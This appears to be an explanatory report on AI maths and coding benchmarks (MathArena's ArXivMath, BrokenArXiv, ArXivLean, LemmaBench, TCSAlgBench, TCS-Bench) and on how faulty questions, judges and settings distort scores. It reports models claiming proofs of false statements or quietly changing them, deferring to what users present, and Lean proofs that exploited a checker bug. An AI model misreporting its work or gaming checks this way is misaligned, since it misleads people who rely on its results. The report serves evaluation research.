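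Gemini's set was the hardest for all four solvers. Gemini itself scored 25 points lower on it than on GPT-6.1 Sol's set, and most of that gap must come from questions that were sound but harder. Nobody had reviewed the questions by hand, so Gemini's set may also have contained more faulty ones. But GPT-6.1 Sol's answers matched the reference in 89% of attempts, which suggests that at most about 11% of Gemini's questions had wrong reference answers, too few to explain the whole gap.

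The choice of question writer can therefore change a score considerably even when the ranking stays the same. If MathArena switched question writers, a monthly drop in scores might reflect the new writer rather than the models' ability.

The stable ranking is also less reassuring for models of similar strength. Opus 5.5 beat Gemini 4 Argon on every set in this experiment, but Gemini scored higher in the regular September edition, where it had tools and ran at high reasoning effort. In the experiment, Gemini ran at medium effort because it kept failing to complete its runs at high effort.

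### Why hard tests collect faulty questions

A question is faulty if it is ambiguous, lacks a necessary condition, or has a wrong reference answer. As with LiveMathematicianBench, a test maker who keeps only the questions that good models fail will also keep the faulty ones.

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 competition problems are faulty, and that the best models fail those and 20 of the sound ones. In a test built from these 40 problems, half would be faulty, compared with 2% of the original collection.

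MathArena ran into this issue with Apex, a set of very hard problems from 2025 competitions. It looked for problems that four leading models had each failed in all four attempts. Late in construction, the set had 24 problems, but the team had to remove 12 after checking the problems and the human solutions more thoroughly.

Difficult questions are also harder to check. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the original problems in FrontierMath, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

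When a model does well on a test, a few faulty questions can account for most of its failures. If six of a test's 100 questions are faulty, a model that solves 95% of the sound ones and none of the faulty ones will fail, on average, 4.7 sound questions and all six faulty ones. Its score will be 89.3%, and the faulty questions will make up 56% of its failures. Anyone studying those failures to find the model's weaknesses would mostly be studying mistakes in the test.

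In general, if a fraction f of the questions is faulty and the model solves a fraction p of the sound ones, faults account for this share of its failures:

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p))

If a model solved only half of the sound questions, the same six faults would cause 11% of its failures. So a test that is good enough for one generation of models can become misleading for the next, even if its questions stay the same.

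ArXivMath is less exposed to flawed questions than Apex, because it doesn't select questions that models fail. But one day of human review isn't much for research-level mathematics. In eight hours, a reviewer could spend about eight minutes on each of the 57 questions, and less if they also had to read the rejected ones.

GPT-6.1 Sol's scores give a rough upper limit on the number of questions with wrong reference answers. It missed two of the August questions, so at most two had wrong reference answers, unless the model made the same mistake as the reference. In October it missed about one attempt in ten, so up to four of the 47 questions could be faulty. Four faulty questions would account for nearly all of its failures that month.

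Under the original method, the team rechecked the questions after models had answered them, because the answers sometimes revealed an ambiguity. It removed only questions with serious, confirmed faults and rarely changed the others, because a significant rewording could have helped models that had already seen the question.

### When the test settings are at fault

A model can also lose marks because of how the test is run. MathArena includes problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require programming. In September 2025, MathArena let each model run code up to 20 times per problem, which was plenty for the models of the time. A few months later, a user reported that the limit was probably holding some open models back. When MathArena raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%.

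The limit had been the same for every model, but open models often came close to it, while closed models were better at following the instruction to keep within 20 runs. The open models' scores therefore partly measured how sparingly they used code.

Another error came from the prompt's use of "think step by step", a common instruction meant to improve reasoning. For some reason, it made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early. The model scored well below the figure Google had reported, and sometimes failed easy problems while solving harder ones. Its score rose significantly after MathArena deleted the phrase, which no longer appears in any of the project's prompts.

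MathArena found this fault because it tries to reproduce developers' own scores before publishing its results. Most such errors never reached the leaderboard, but some stayed on it for a while.

Anthropic notes that its own run of Claude Opus 4.8 on the June edition scored higher than the model's result on MathArena's leaderboard, and doesn't explain the difference. In the same comparison, Opus 5 scored 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.7%, but the first score came from Anthropic's own test and the second from the leaderboard. Some of that four-point lead may therefore come from differences in settings.

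## BrokenArXiv and ArXivLean: false claims and machine-checked proofs

A correct guess earns full marks on ArXivMath. Grading proofs would fix this, but expert graders are slow and expensive, and model judges can score proofs too highly. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, while human graders gave them 47.0%. The MathArena team has therefore built two benchmarks that don't require a human or model to judge whether a proof is correct. BrokenArXiv asks models to prove false claims, so any claimed proof must be wrong. ArXivLean asks for proofs in a language that a computer can check. By autumn 2026, the best models almost never claimed to have proved a false statement, but no model in MathArena's main comparison had solved half of the ArXivLean problems.

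### From altered theorems to refuted conjectures

The first BrokenArXiv editions, in early 2026, used altered theorems. Gemini 3.1 Pro took a true statement from a paper's abstract and wrote a plausible version that contradicted it. This produced around 300 candidates a month, of which about 50 passed automated filters and human review. The prompt simply told models to try to prove the altered statement.

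One February question concerns Lights Out, a game played on a network of points that each have a lamp. All the lamps start on, and pressing a point switches its lamp and those of its neighbours. The source paper describes the networks in which pressing every point is the only way to turn all the lamps off. Every point in such a network must have an even number of neighbours, and the network must have an odd number of matchings, which are sets of links that share no endpoints. The altered version counts only perfect matchings, which cover every point.

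A square of four points disproves the altered version. Pressing all four points is the only solution, and the square has seven matchings: the empty one, four single links and two pairs of opposite links. Only the two pairs are perfect matchings, so the number of perfect matchings is even. Most models found this counterexample, and the average score was 72.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in three of its four runs, once by claiming to prove the false statement and twice by correcting it without saying so.

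Another February question had an average score of 0%. It stated a result about convex sets for every dimension from two upwards, although the result holds in two dimensions and fails in three. Most models proved the two-dimensional case and asserted that the other cases followed.

By August, models had become so good at refuting altered theorems that MathArena switched to claims from the mathematical literature. It uses the same monthly extraction steps as for ArXivMath, but now accepts only papers whose main result refutes an earlier claim, which becomes the test statement. A verifying model reads the whole paper and must derive the refutation itself before a person reviews the item. The editions from August to October contain 163 claims.

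One August claim is about groups, which are sets with an operation similar to multiplication. It states that in some group with an odd number of elements, two elements chosen at random commute (give the same product in either order) with probability exactly 1/17. A model could refute the Lights Out statement by trying small networks, but it can't refute this claim by trying small groups, because a larger group might still have the property.

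### Scoring behaviour instead of mathematics

A model judge gives each response between 0 and 3 points.

| Points | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Claims to prove the false statement |
| 1 | Quietly changes the statement and proves the new version |
| 2 | Admits that it changed the statement, that its proof is incomplete or that it can't find one |
| 3 | Says that the statement is false |

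If the changed statement still directly contradicts the paper's result, the response gets at most 1 point. An empty response gets 0.

None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August questions claimed a proof. In 77, the model identified the statement as false, and in the other 91 it said that it could not prove the statement. If the judge capped none of these scores, the total is 77 × 3 + 91 × 2 = 413 points out of 504, or 81.9%.

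A model that always said it couldn't find a proof would score 66.7%. A model that rejected two-thirds of the statements and claimed to have proved the rest would get the same score, although a mathematician could trust it much less. The number of false proofs is therefore worth reporting alongside the score.

The table shows the scores of four of the models compared earlier on ArXivMath.

| Model | August | September | October |
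|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |

BrokenArXiv evidently measures something other than the ability to find answers. Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as Opus 5.5 on ArXivMath, but on BrokenArXiv it scored 23 to 38 points lower, worse than if it had always abstained. Its October average was 39.8%, which means at least 40% of its responses earned 0 or 1 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is much weaker on ArXivMath, beat Gemini in every edition of BrokenArXiv.

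The judging seems reliable. On 100 randomly chosen responses, the judge agreed with a human annotator 95 times, and the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements. Dekoninck and colleagues also had three stronger models regrade the September responses, and each agreed with the original judge at least 96.9% of the time. The choice of judge changed scores by at most 2.3 points, except for Muse Spark Open, whose ambiguous answers earned 5.0 to 7.5 points more from the stronger judges. The original judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored only 26.7% on the September test, so classifying a response is much easier than giving a good one.

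But the judge doesn't assess a model's reasons, so a model could score 100% by calling every statement false. To see whether GPT-6.1 Sol was rejecting everything, Dekoninck and colleagues also asked it to prove the true counterparts of the September claims. It made 106 attempts on the true statements and 106 on the false ones.

| GPT-6.1 Sol's response | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|
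| Says the statement is false | 55 | 2 |
| Admits an incomplete proof | 49 | 34 |
| Claims a full proof | 2 | 70 |

The model does distinguish true statements from false ones. The four responses that got the truth value wrong all concern the same question and cite a 1996 "theorem" that the source paper disproves with a counterexample. The experiment only classified the responses and did not check the proofs, so some of the 70 proofs of true statements may be invalid.

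### What changed after March

GPT-5.4 led the March 2026 edition with 36.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8%. At the time, MathArena graded responses from 0 to 2 and gave full marks for either abstaining or rejecting the statement, so a model could have scored 100% by always abstaining. Gemini's 13.8% average means that at least 72% of its responses scored 0.

One possible explanation is that the models couldn't tell that the statements were false. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this by giving three models the true and altered versions of each of the 56 March statements and asking whether each version was true or false. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged 81.3% of the true statements and 60.7% of the false ones. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 63.4% and 49.1%, and Step 3.5 Flash, from StepFun, scored 52.7% and 41.1%.

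Random guessing would score 50%, so the two weaker models could barely do the task. Gemini could often recognise a false statement when asked whether it was true, but it seldom objected when told to prove one. All three models did better on true statements, and Dekoninck and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards accepting whatever the user presents.

Asking models to check their work had limited benefit. In a second trial, each model criticised its own proof and could revise it up to twice. Gemini's score rose from 13.8% to 34.8% and Step 3.5 Flash's from 7.1% to 27.8%, but GLM 5.1's only rose from 12.1% to 12.5%. The models mostly tried to repair their proofs instead of questioning whether the statement was true.

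The March and August scores aren't directly comparable, because MathArena changed the scale, the source of the claims and the tools. The newer prompt also describes the statement as open, which may make a model more cautious. Still, GPT-6 Astra reaches the top of the range on the March edition too, so much of the improvement is probably real. However, the March papers had been public for months by then, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

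### What Lean can and cannot check

BrokenArXiv can catch an invalid proof only because the statement being proved is false. ArXivLean checks proofs of true statements using Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof, and Mathlib, a large shared library, supplies standard definitions and theorems.

The kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement. It can't establish that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with a standard theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded.) It gives three Lean versions, all of which Lean accepts as well-formed:

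- The faithful version adds that the set is not empty, a condition that the English sentence leaves out.
- The second version omits this condition. It is false, because an empty set has no point at which a maximum could occur, so no model can prove it.
- The third version reverses the order of "there is" and "for every". It states that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as large. This is trivial, since x can be y itself.

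The second mistake would lower a model's score and the third would raise it. Lean's arithmetic can also change a statement's meaning. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0.

Such faults are common in older benchmarks. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem or showing that its conditions contradicted each other. Many of the versions share problems, so the counts don't give an error rate.

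A program can't check whether a formal statement is faithful by comparing it with a reference answer, because one sentence may have several faithful Lean versions, as *Beyond Compilation* (2026) points out. Someone has to judge whether the two statements mean the same thing. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) tests whether language models can do this by asking them to label pairs of informal and formal statements as aligned or misaligned.

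### How ArXivLean turns a paper into a Lean problem

Formalization is expensive, so ArXivLean has a new edition quarterly rather than monthly. For the June edition, Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted theorems and GPT-5.5 translated them into Lean. Separate checks covered the assumptions and the conclusion. The September edition used GPT-6 Astra instead.

MathArena's prompts address several of the faults described above. The translating model must use Mathlib's definitions where they exist and return nothing if it can't produce a faithful version. Another check is for conditions missing from the abstract, such as n > 1. Finally, a team member experienced in Lean compares each formal statement with the original claim.

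The tested model receives the statement in both English and Lean. It can write any number of intermediate lemmas and check its proof before submitting, so it should be able to detect whether it has succeeded. A flawed proof is much harder to present as correct in Lean than in ordinary writing.

The final check uses Lean's Comparator, a program which checks that the model has proved the original statement without altering its meaning. Comparator also restricts which axioms a proof may use and can run a second kernel as a cross-check. These precautions are needed because models have exploited weaknesses in Lean before. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three supposed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on a bug that let Lean report success without the usual kernel check. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and ArXivLean uses a later version.

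Comparator assumes that the formal statement is correct. One contributor warns in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* that having an AI generate the trusted statement file "seems like an easy trap for correctness". ArXivLean uses an AI for this, so it depends heavily on the human reviewer.

### A bias towards short statements and manageable proofs

The extraction step favours results that can be stated concisely in Mathlib's vocabulary. The reviewer then keeps only those whose proofs someone could reasonably write in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues say models would score near zero without this second restriction, which they plan to relax in future editions. Combinatorics, which often needs few specialised definitions, supplied 50.9% of the source papers for the September edition.

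A problem from March shows how easy the suitable part of a paper can be. It concerns a continuous, non-constant function F on the positive numbers, with F(1) = 0, and a symmetric polynomial P of degree at most two. For all x and y,

F(xy) + F(x/y) = P(F(x), F(y))

The task, which is the easier part of the paper's central theorem, is to prove that P(u, v) = 2u + 2v + cuv for some constant c. Setting y = 1 gives 2F(x) = P(F(x), 0). Since F is continuous and not constant, it takes infinitely many values, so P(u, 0) must equal 2u for every u. By symmetry P(0, v) = 2v, which leaves only the coefficient of uv undetermined. Four general-purpose models and Aristotle, a system built for formal proofs, solved the problem in essentially this way.

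No model solved another March problem, which was to prove the main result of a 17-page paper. The result is that certain large, highly symmetric networks contain a route that visits every point once and returns to its start. The paper's proof uses several recent theorems that Mathlib lacks. But the models didn't even produce a convincing outline in ordinary language, so the mathematics seems to have been a bigger obstacle than Lean.

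### The September 2026 scores

The September edition, the latest for which MathArena has reported scores, has 53 problems.

| Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.2% | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.6% | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.8% | 19 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 9 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, which leads on ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv, came third on ArXivLean. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 benefits from being better at coding. That may be true, but a lead of six problems is weak evidence. Each of the top three models has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the order could easily change with another set of problems.

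Some of the unsolved problems may also be false because of translation errors. Human review should make these rare, but MathArena gives no error rate for the formal statements.

Dekoninck and colleagues propose a harder version that would partly solve this by formalizing open problems together with their negations and letting the model prove either one. If a mistranslation made a statement false, a model could reveal the error by proving the negation. A proof of either version would settle an open problem if the translation was faithful.

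## LemmaBench and TCSAlgBench: proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians still usually write proofs in ordinary language rather than in Lean. LemmaBench and TCSAlgBench test whether models can write such proofs for statements from recent papers, and a language model judges whether each proof is correct. The best model's score on LemmaBench rose from 12.3% in the August 2025 edition to 40.8% in April 2026, but experts have checked only 44 of the accepted proofs, all from the first edition. On TCSAlgBench, which appeared in September 2026, the best system solved 25.4% of the problems at least once in five runs.

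### Why proofs cover more mathematics but are harder to grade

Nearly every theorem in a paper comes with a proof, including the inequalities and existence theorems that RealMath has to discard. RealMath could use under 2% of the theorems it found, while the first edition of LemmaBench kept about 64% of the lemmas it found and the third kept 42%.

Grading is much harder, though. Two correct proofs of a theorem may share hardly a sentence, so a program can't just compare a model's proof with the paper's. The grader has to follow the whole argument, because one false step can invalidate it, and distinguish a real gap from a step that any reader could fill in. Lean avoids this problem, but *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical computer science, identifies translation into Lean as the worst bottleneck for current models.

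### From a lemma to a self-contained problem

Antoine Peyronnet, Fabian Gloeckle and Amaury Hayat built *LemmaBench* from lemmas because they are usually narrower than theorems and easier for current models to prove. A program searches the source files of one week's papers for passages marked as lemmas. Since February 2026, it has skipped lemmas with a citation, because the paper is probably restating an older result.

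Many lemmas make no sense on their own. One from a February 2026 paper by Washburn and Zlatanović reads: "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even." A reader can't tell what the three functions are or what "reciprocal" means here. The definitions are elsewhere in the paper:

- F is defined on the positive numbers, and it is reciprocal if F(x) = F(1/x) for every x.
- G(t) = F(e^t)
- H(t) = G(t) + 1

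With these definitions, the proof takes one line: G(−t) = F(e^(−t)) = F(1/e^t) = F(e^t) = G(t), so G is even, and adding 1 doesn't change that. Most of the difficulty was in finding the definitions. Other lemmas are much harder, but each problem counts equally towards the score.

Peyronnet and colleagues treat undergraduate concepts such as continuity and vector spaces as known, and they tried two ways of finding the other definitions and assumptions a lemma needs. In the first, a model reads all the text before the lemma and extracts them. In the second, a model lists the unfamiliar objects in the lemma, a search program finds paragraphs that seem relevant, and another model reads only those. Full reading takes five to ten times as many tokens but misses less. With GPT-5, 78.5% of the first edition's lemmas passed as self-contained after full reading, compared with 49.4% after a search,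 so LemmaBench uses full reading.

A model decides whether a lemma passes. Human mathematicians reviewed many of these decisions, and the share of passed lemmas they confirmed ranged from 75.5% for GPT-4 with search to 96.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with full reading. The share was 90.0% for GPT-5 with full reading, which LemmaBench adopted.

The 96.5% is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. GPT-5 rechecked the 254 lemmas that Gemini had extracted and passed. It accepted 183, and the human reviewers agreed with all of them. It rejected the other 71, but the reviewers found that 17 were self-contained. That makes 200 good lemmas out of 254, or 79%. Gemini also seems to have checked GPT-5's lemmas too leniently. It passed 293 of 296, although humans rejected about a tenth of GPT-5's lemmas.

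A missing definition can lower a model's score by leaving a term unclear, or raise it by letting the model choose a convenient meaning and prove an easier statement. If the 90% figure still held for the April 2026 edition, about 12 of its 120 problems would have this fault.

### Three editions and several judges

The table shows the best model's result in each edition. Each model had one attempt at each lemma.

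| Papers from | Lemmas found | Judged self-contained | Best model | Proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week of August 2025 | 376 | about 240 | GPT-5 | 12.3% |
| First week of February 2026 | 677 | 358 | GPT-5 | 29.6% |
| Last week of April 2026 | 287 | 120 | GPT-5.5 | 40.8% |

Peyronnet and colleagues interpret these figures as very fast progress. But GPT-5 was the best model in both of the first two editions, and its score more than doubled between them. Unless OpenAI had changed the model it called GPT-5, most of that rise must come from easier lemmas, better extraction or more generous grading. Only the rise from February to April coincides with a new model, and the lemmas changed then too.

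In the first edition, each model graded its own proofs. GPT-5 accepted 12.3% of its proofs, DeepSeek-R1 11.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7%. In the later editions, several models graded every proof, and the headline score came from the strictest judge. That judge was GPT-5 in February and GPT-5.5 in April. Each was also the best model in its edition, so its headline score still came from grading its own proofs.

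The April results show how much depends on the judge.

| Author of the proofs | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 | Judge: DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 65.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 30.8% | 69.2% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.3% | 51.8% | 40.9% |

Replacing GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 as the judge adds 25 points to GPT-5.5's score, which is more than the gap between the best and worst provers under any one judge. It also changes the winner, because Gemini ranks its own proofs first, by four out of 120, while the other two judges score GPT-5.5's higher.

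Peyronnet and colleagues also tried a stricter method, in which the judge marks each step separately and one bad step fails the whole proof. With this method, GPT-5.5's April score fell from 40.8% to 20.8%. The method can be too harsh. In one February case, GPT-5 rejected a correct proof that it had written because one step included an unjustified side remark. GPT-5 wrote in its verdict that the main argument was correct and that nothing later used the remark. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both accepted the proof. Judges disagreed about the overall verdict on 20% to 35% of proofs, depending on which model had written them.

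### What false acceptances do to a score

For the first edition, expert mathematicians checked 44 proofs that the model judges had accepted. They confirmed 83% of GPT-5's proofs, 80% of DeepSeek-R1's and 67% of Gemini's. With 10 to 20 proofs per model, one proof changes these percentages by 5 to 10 points. Peyronnet and colleagues had no expert results for the 2026 editions, but they expect newer judges to do at least as well.

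If experts confirmed 83% of the accepted proofs in April, GPT-5.5's 40.8% would become 33.9%. At 67%, it would become 27.3%.

This correction may be too large, because the share of accepted proofs that are wrong depends on the prover as well as the judge. Suppose a model proves a fraction p of the problems correctly, and the judge accepts a fraction s of the correct proofs and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The reported score is then

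p × s + (1 − p) × f

If a judge accepts every correct proof and 2.5% of the wrong ones, a model that correctly proves 10% of the problems scores about 12%, and 18% of its accepted proofs are wrong. A model that correctly proves 40% scores 41.5%, and under 4% of its accepted proofs are wrong.

The first case is close to GPT-5's result in August 2025. If the judges rejected no correct proofs, the figures for all three models in that edition imply that each judge accepted about 2.5% of the wrong ones. Gemini may therefore have been no worse a judge than GPT-5. It had fewer correct proofs to accept, so its mistakes made up a larger share of the proofs it accepted.

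At the same 2.5% rate, GPT-5.5's true April score would be about 39%. The plausible range is therefore 27% to 39%, and the true figure could be higher if the judge rejected many correct proofs. A stronger model may also make subtler mistakes that a judge is more likely to miss. Experts would have to check the newer proofs to narrow the range.

False acceptances matter most when scores are low, as they still are on many proof benchmarks.

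### How well do models grade proofs?

The larger studies of model judges use olympiad problems, which have published solutions and marking schemes. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Their grades were within one point of each other 85% of the time, and none of the 20 models tested matched their level of agreement. But the experts gave the same grade only 58% of the time, so some disagreement is normal even among people.

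Combining several judges helps, but requiring them all to agree means rejecting more good proofs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs that humans had already graded. Each model also received a correct solution. When two votes out of three were enough, the panel accepted 91% of the proofs that humans had passed, but about a quarter of its acceptances were wrong. When all three had to agree, about one acceptance in seven was wrong, but the panel accepted 78% of the proofs that humans had passed.

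About a third of the proofs in that collection were good. On a harder test where only a tenth were good, the formula above implies that more than 40% of the unanimous acceptances would be wrong, even if the judges assessed good and bad proofs as accurately as before.

Whether the judge has a correct solution to compare with also matters. On a smaller sample, Grayzel found that the best cheap models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at pass-or-fail decisions. In an earlier study by Naik and colleagues, which didn't use reference solutions, cheap models were around 10% less accurate than the leading ones. Grayzel suggests that a reference makes the judge's task easier and doesn't claim that the result extends to judging without one, which is what LemmaBench's judges do.

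Judges can also reject a proof for the wrong reason. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph-theory proofs, human experts attributed the errors on one topic to invented facts, while the model judge attributed them to the choice of algorithm. This may be because the judge misses subtle mistakes about definitions in long proofs.

The obvious alternative is human referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) describes a test of several AI systems on ten problems that arose in mathematicians' own research. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, two or three referees reviewed the answers to each problem without knowing which system had written them, and gave grades ranging from essentially flawless to rejected. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven problems basically right. These grades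 are more trustworthy than a model's, but this much refereeing would be hard to repeat for hundreds of new problems every few months.

### TCSAlgBench: hiding the paper's method

The 398 problems in *TCSAlgBench* come from 138 papers at two 2026 conferences: STOC, on the theory of computing, and COLT, on learning theory. Chutong Yang and colleagues chose papers whose main results concern how much time or data a computation needs. Each problem is to prove one of a paper's main theorems, which is usually a bigger task than proving a lemma.

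Such a theorem often names the paper's own algorithm, and its proof relies on the paper's lemmas. Supplying either could reveal much of the solution, so after adding missing definitions, the software deletes the paper's lemmas, propositions and corollaries. It also rewrites a claim about "Algorithm 1" as a claim that some algorithm with the same guarantee exists, so the model has to find one itself.

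One example, from the paper *Calibeating Made Simple*, can be explained with weather forecasts. Each day, a forecaster announces a chance of rain. A learner sees the forecast, makes its own prediction and then sees the weather, and a scoring rule assigns a loss to each prediction. The learner competes against an improved version of the forecaster. On all the days when the forecaster said 70%, the improved version uses the single prediction that would have worked best across those days, and it does the same for every other forecast value.

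The theorem assumes a prediction algorithm A whose total loss over any T days exceeds that of the best fixed prediction by at most α(T), where α is concave, meaning its growth never speeds up. By the theorem, if the forecaster uses k different values, some algorithm has a total loss at most k × α(T/k) above the improved forecaster's.

Most of the work is finding the algorithm, which the problem does not describe. The algorithm runs a separate copy of A for each forecast value, so one copy handles all the 70% days, another all the 30% days, and so on. The rest of the proof is short. A copy that handles n days loses at most α(n) more than the best fixed prediction for those days, so the total excess is at most the sum of these α(n) terms. Because α is concave, that sum is largest when every copy handles T/k days, which gives a bound of k × α(T/k).

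Hiding the algorithm can give the new statement an easier solution that the original theorem ruled out, such as feeding A artificial inputs for which its guarantee doesn't hold. A model looks for such cases and adds a restriction where necessary. Other rules require each problem to specify who knows what and when, since in the weather example, a learner who saw the weather before predicting could copy it.

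Yang and colleagues developed their rules on 21 problems, then checked another 40 by hand and judged them all to be self-contained and faithful to the papers. Even with no faults found in a sample of that size, up to about 7% of the 337 problems they didn't review could still be faulty.

During the test, the model works offline with a library of papers that the source paper cites. It can use their results, but the library doesn't include the source paper.

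A separate step first checks any results quoted from the library against the originals. GPT-5.5 then judges the proof three times, and the proof passes if at least two verdicts are favourable. The judge sees the problem and the model's proof, but not the paper's proof.

### Five attempts at each problem

When models had a single attempt and no feedback, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 6.8%. Models usually did better when they could revise their proofs in response to a critic. Yang and colleagues call this method discussion. They also gave GPT-5.5 a larger budget and tried three ways of breaking a theorem into smaller claims.

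| Model and method | Solved in first run | Solved in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ten rounds of discussion | 18.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.5, discussion with larger budget | 15.1% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one level of smaller claims | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.5, tree search over smaller claims | 19.3% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.5, plan revised after failures | 18.1% | 25.4% |

Planning achieved the highest coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in five runs. It also produced about nine times as many output tokens as discussion did with the same budget. GPT-5.5 had scored 83.6% on ArXivMath's June edition, where only the final answer counts.

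Five-run coverage gives the judge five chances to accept a wrong proof. If a judge accepted 2.5% of wrong proofs, independently each time, a model that could prove nothing would still appear to solve about 12% of the problems. The real effect is probably smaller, since a judge that catches a mistake once will often catch it again, but the judge's accuracy still matters more than it would with a single run.

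One of the researchers read ten accepted proofs by GPT-5.5 and found them all correct. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if a quarter of the accepted proofs were wrong, ten chosen at random would all be correct about 6% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 regrade the same proofs, which helps to show whether GPT-5.5 was favouring its own work. GPT-5.6 Sol's five-run total barely changed, from 94 problems to 93. GPT-5.5's total rose from 101 to 103 with planning, but fell from 84 to 72 with discussion and from 96 to 84 with tree search. Planning stayed first, but tree search dropped from second to third. Similar totals don't guarantee that the two judges accepted the same proofs, and both could have missed the same mistakes.

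### TCS-Bench: a judge with the paper's proof

A third benchmark, *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026), contains 300 proof tasks from papers at the STOC, FOCS and SODA conferences between 2020 and 2026. Its judge, a cheap model called Gemini 3.1 Flash, receives more information than the earlier judges because it is given the paper's proof alongside the candidate's. It gives four verdicts on each proof, and at least three must be favourable for the proof to pass.

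This judge agreed with human experts on over 90% of 100 proofs, half of which were correct. Paparas and colleagues call the proofs held out, but they also describe tuning the judge's instructions on the same grading task, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. A reference proof should help a judge spot a missing step, but it could also make the judge too likely to reject a valid proof that takes a different route.

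TCS-Bench also controls difficulty differently, by varying how many of a paper's supporting results the model sees. Its makers first map which results in the paper depend on which others. If a theorem follows from a lemma, the easy version supplies the lemma and a harder version leaves it out, so the model has to fill the gap. The makers can hide more lemmas as models improve. Because the benchmark has no library of earlier work, they skip theorems whose proofs use outside results that the paper doesn't restate.

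In August 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.3% and GPT-5.6 Pro scored 68%. Google's Colosseum, a harness that produced proofs with two Gemini models and chose between them, reached 71%. Claude Opus 5 scored 32.8%, but it ran out of tokens on 162 of the 300 tasks. It solved about 71% of the tasks it finished, so its score mostly reflects the token limit.

These scores are much higher than TCSAlgBench's, but the tasks are often easier. Many supply the paper's own lemmas, and some require proving only a minor result. Papers from 2020 are also old enough for models to have seen the proofs in training.

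Grading errors could also distort the comparison between models. If the judge misgraded 10% of both correct and incorrect proofs, a model that could prove nothing would score 10% and a perfect one 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's true score would then be about 25% and GPT-5.6 Pro's about 73%, a wider gap than the reported one.

While building Colosseum, Paparas and colleagues found that models grade their own proofs poorly, but that critiques by a different model separate correct proofs from incorrect ones well. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its repeated verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so repeating the check added little information. These findings are a reason for caution about LemmaBench's headline scores, which come from models grading their own proofs. They also suggest that TCSAlgBench's three votes would be more informative if they came from three different models.

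## Live software benchmarks: new issues from code repositories

Programs are easier to grade than written proofs, which need an expert or a capable model to judge them, because anyone can test a program by running it. Live software benchmarks give a model faults that programmers have recently fixed in public projects, then run the projects' own tests on the model's fixes. This yields thousands of realistic problems, but the tests are less reliable than they look. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, the best-known collection, in February 2026, partly because of faulty tests. In a review of AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, maintainers of three projects would have rejected roughly half.

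### How a fixed fault becomes a test problem

Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users report faults by opening an issue. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Many pull requests also add tests, small programs that check the new behaviour.

To make a test problem, a benchmark maker separates the human fix from the tests that came with it, then runs those tests on the code from before the fix, both with and without the fix applied. At least one test must fail without the fix and pass with it. The maker also keeps tests that pass both times, because they catch changes that break something else. The model receives the issue text and the old code, but not the tests. It solves the problem only if every test passes after its change.

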